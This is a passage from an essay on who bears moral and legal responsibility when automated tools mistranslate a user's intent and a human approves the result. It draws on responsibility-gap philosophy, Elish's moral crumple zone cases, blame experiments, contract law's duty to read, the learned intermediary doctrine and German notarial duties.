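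The bias can bear on both the approver's excuse and the designer's responsibility without contradiction, because her excuse depends on what she could have done about one rule, while the case against the designer depends on what it could have predicted and changed across all the rules.

Foreseeable misuse counts against a tool's maker only to the extent that a better design was available. Makers of kitchen knives can foresee cut fingers, but they aren't responsible for every one, because a knife that couldn't cut fingers couldn't cut food either. Makers of access tools do have a better design available, since a tool that flags missing end dates works as well as one that doesn't and costs little more.

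An approval step that catches a fifth of the errors is better than none, and the tool maker may include one for that reason. But the tool maker can't then claim that it reasonably relied on approvers to catch the rest.

### Whether there is a gap at all

So far there has always been someone to blame. Matthias thinks there may be nobody to blame when machines can learn, and that society must either give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

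Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a related argument about an autonomous weapon that commits what would ordinarily be a war crime. The programmers built it to choose for itself, the commanding officer could not control its choice, and nobody can punish a machine. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes the passage in which Sparrow considers blaming the officer anyway. The drawback, Sparrow writes, is that officers would sometimes be entirely responsible "for actions over which they had no control".

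An approver who understood the particular act and could have stopped it is in a different position from Sparrow's officer, because she agreed to that act. If she didn't understand it or couldn't have stopped it, her approval only makes her appear to have had control, and Sparrow's objection to holding the officer responsible applies to her too.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the responsibility gap is several problems. The last column applies their four gaps to the contractor's folder.

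| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise with the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whose intention, knowledge or control makes blame fair | The screen hid the missing date, and nobody could have known that the translator dropped it |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | The manager cannot tell the contractor's employer why the rule had no end date |
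| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their acts to the public | The folder belongs to a tax office, and only the vendor's engineers understand the rule |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | The product team, the administrator and the manager each leave the checking to the others |

An approval step can narrow one of these gaps by providing a person to blame, but it may widen another by making the product team less careful, because the team expects someone else to catch mistakes.

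Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that responsibility gaps can arise without machines that learn, as when many people in a bureaucracy or company each contribute a little to a harm. This fits the UCSF and Citibank cases, where the software followed fixed rules. They criticise what they call technical solutionism, the hope that better technology alone will fix problems of responsibility. A clearer approval screen is open to the same criticism if the approver still has no time to read it.

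Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* argues that practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. It rejects both the pessimists who want to stop using AI systems and the optimists who want to bridge the gap, because both assume that the gap exists.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues instead that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because machines can relieve people of the burden of certain terrible choices. Even if this is right about those choices, it gives no reason to welcome a gap in responsibility for a dropped end date, which is a mistake rather than a dilemma.

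For most of the tools in these cases, Tigard and Kiener seem closer to the truth than Matthias. A tool maker that can't predict a particular mistranslation can still measure how often its tool mistranslates, and somebody decided to release it at that rate. A true gap in culpability is most likely when careful testing would not have revealed that kind of error and no approver could have seen it. Even then, someone can owe an explanation or compensation.

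SmarterArticles describes a framework in the journal *Digital Society* of a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes over the steps of an AI agent's workflow. This fits the loss of control, since a person who approves one step out of ten may control very little, but it is misleading about responsibility as a whole because whoever arranged the ten steps keeps all of theirs.

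Medsker and Virmani make a similar point about the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, whereas philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can govern itself by moral principles. When a company explains a failure by its system's "autonomous" behaviour, it implies some of the philosophers' meaning and draws attention away from the people who set the system's permissions and deployed it.

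In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 29 experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail, and 72% agreed. The accompanying article recommended naming a human accountable for every decision and governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it. According to SmarterArticles, these recommendations are in tension because an organisation can name a person far more easily than it can govern a system. A court or a newspaper may then look only for the name.

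### The moral crumple zone

Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from accidents in which this happened. In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor. The operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, so they shut off pumps that would have helped. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident. Two weeks after the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

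Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose until the wings lost lift. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Airbus had begun replacing sensors of this type, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

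Elish objects that the operators and pilots, whatever mistakes they made, absorbed blame for a system that its designers, managers and regulators controlled at least as much. She thinks certification contributes to this in aviation. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes badly, only the pilot can count as having failed. Approval screens can have the same effect if a tool is considered to have done its job once it displays the rule, because every error that gets through then counts as the approver's.

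She also gives a case in which no crumple zone formed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. The technicians could learn of the overdoses only from patients' reports of pain. The accidents became public only after months of investigation, and the press blamed the computer.

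The Therac-25 technicians escaped blame partly because the machine hid the problem from them. The Flight 447 pilots had enough information in principle, but the system left them badly placed to use it. Displaying the translation moves the approver closer to the pilots' position. This is an improvement if she also gets the time and authority to act on what she sees, but without them she becomes easier to blame and is hardly better able to prevent the harm.

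An approver is a crumple zone only if she is blamed for more than she could control and that blame lets people with more control escape scrutiny. Not every approver who complains of unfair blame meets both conditions. Fratta, for example, had real authority at Citibank and could have asked someone to look up the fields in the manual.

### Explanations and experiments on blame

Lima and colleagues worry about people with even less control, those about whom an algorithm makes decisions. An explanation such as "we refused your loan because you lack collateral" suggests that the applicant controlled the outcome, although it may give her nothing she can act on. Observers may then hold her partly responsible for the refusal. Designers choose what the explanation contains, so they can also use it to draw attention away from themselves.

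Lima and colleagues add that explanations may shift blame to the algorithm. How much people blame someone depends partly on the reasons behind the act, and a system that gives reasons can seem to have them. These predictions come from research on how people assign blame, not from an experiment comparing systems with and without explanations. Lima and colleagues want designers to test explanations on users and affected people before release, but they don't conclude that designers are always solely responsible.

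The paper, which is not mainly about approvers, notes that users of an algorithm may absorb responsibility from its designers because they are closer to the harm. An approver who has seen a plain-English restatement is even closer to the harm.

Experiments show that people blame machines. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha ran two experiments with 200 participants each, using descriptions of bail decisions by humans and by AI systems. Participants blamed humans and AI systems to a similar degree for the same task, but assigned humans greater duties and more responsibility for future conduct.

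Experiments on shared control are more relevant to approval. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cars that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

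A mistranslation that an approver misses has the same structure, because the tool and the person each make an error. If the result carries over, observers will tend to put little blame on the tool in these cases. It may not, because participants judged imaginary car accidents rather than payments or access rules, but the result fits the news coverage that Elish describes.

How the public assigns blame can influence who is held legally liable, even though it doesn't settle who deserves the blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, meaning the same intuitions people use outside court.

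### Contracts, drug warnings and German notaries

In English and American contract law, a signature usually binds a person to a document whether or not she read it. In the 1934 English case *L'Estrange v Graucob*, a café owner bought a cigarette machine that didn't work. She lost her claim because she had signed an order form with an exclusion clause in small print.

This "duty to read" governs the relationship between the signer and the other party to the contract, who needs to be able to rely on the signature, so it helps the tool maker less than it seems to. The American input-error rule works similarly when a customer clicks past a confirmation screen. The tool maker is more like a lawyer who drafts a contract for a client. If the lawyer leaves out a clause the client asked for and the client signs, the contract may well bind the client, but she can still sue the lawyer for careless drafting.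 Her failure to read the contract might reduce what she recovers.

The duty to read has limits even between the parties. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential American summary of the law, a standard term is not part of the contract if the business had reason to believe that the customer would not have signed if she had known about it. Knowing that people don't read a text can therefore count against whoever wrote it.

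American law on prescription drugs comes closer to a real transfer of responsibility. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, a drug manufacturer generally fulfils its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. The doctor then has to decide what the warning means for a particular patient.

The doctrine makes sense because the doctor has medical training, knows the patient and makes an individual judgement. Some courts have refused to apply it to mass vaccinations, where no doctor assesses each person. The doctrine relieves the manufacturer only of the duty to warn the patient directly, so the manufacturer is still responsible for a contaminated batch. A tool maker that wanted similar protection would need approvers who are trained for the task and assess each artefact. A manager who clicks through 40 access rules is closer to the mass vaccination case, because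 nobody assesses each rule.

German law, by contrast, requires a notary for some important transactions, including sales of land. Under the *Beurkundungsgesetz*, the statute on notarial deeds, the notary must find out what the parties want, clarify the facts, explain the legal consequences and record the parties' declarations clearly. If there is doubt about whether the deal reflects what they truly want, the notary should discuss it with them. The notary then reads the deed aloud, and the parties approve and sign it.

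Reading the deed aloud is a very thorough way of showing the parties the translation, but it doesn't discharge the notary's other duties. A notary who never asked what the parties wanted can't answer a claim simply by pointing to their signatures. Notaries are personally liable for breaches of duty, although one who was merely negligent usually has to pay only if the injured person can't recover the loss elsewhere.

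This procedure would be too expensive for every access rule or online purchase, but software can imitate the most useful part at little cost. Besides showing the manager what it wrote, a tool can find out what she wants by asking whether a contractor should be able to open the folder next Tuesday. The notary's liability is harder to imitate, because the tool maker would have to accept it in its contracts or a legislature would have to impose it.
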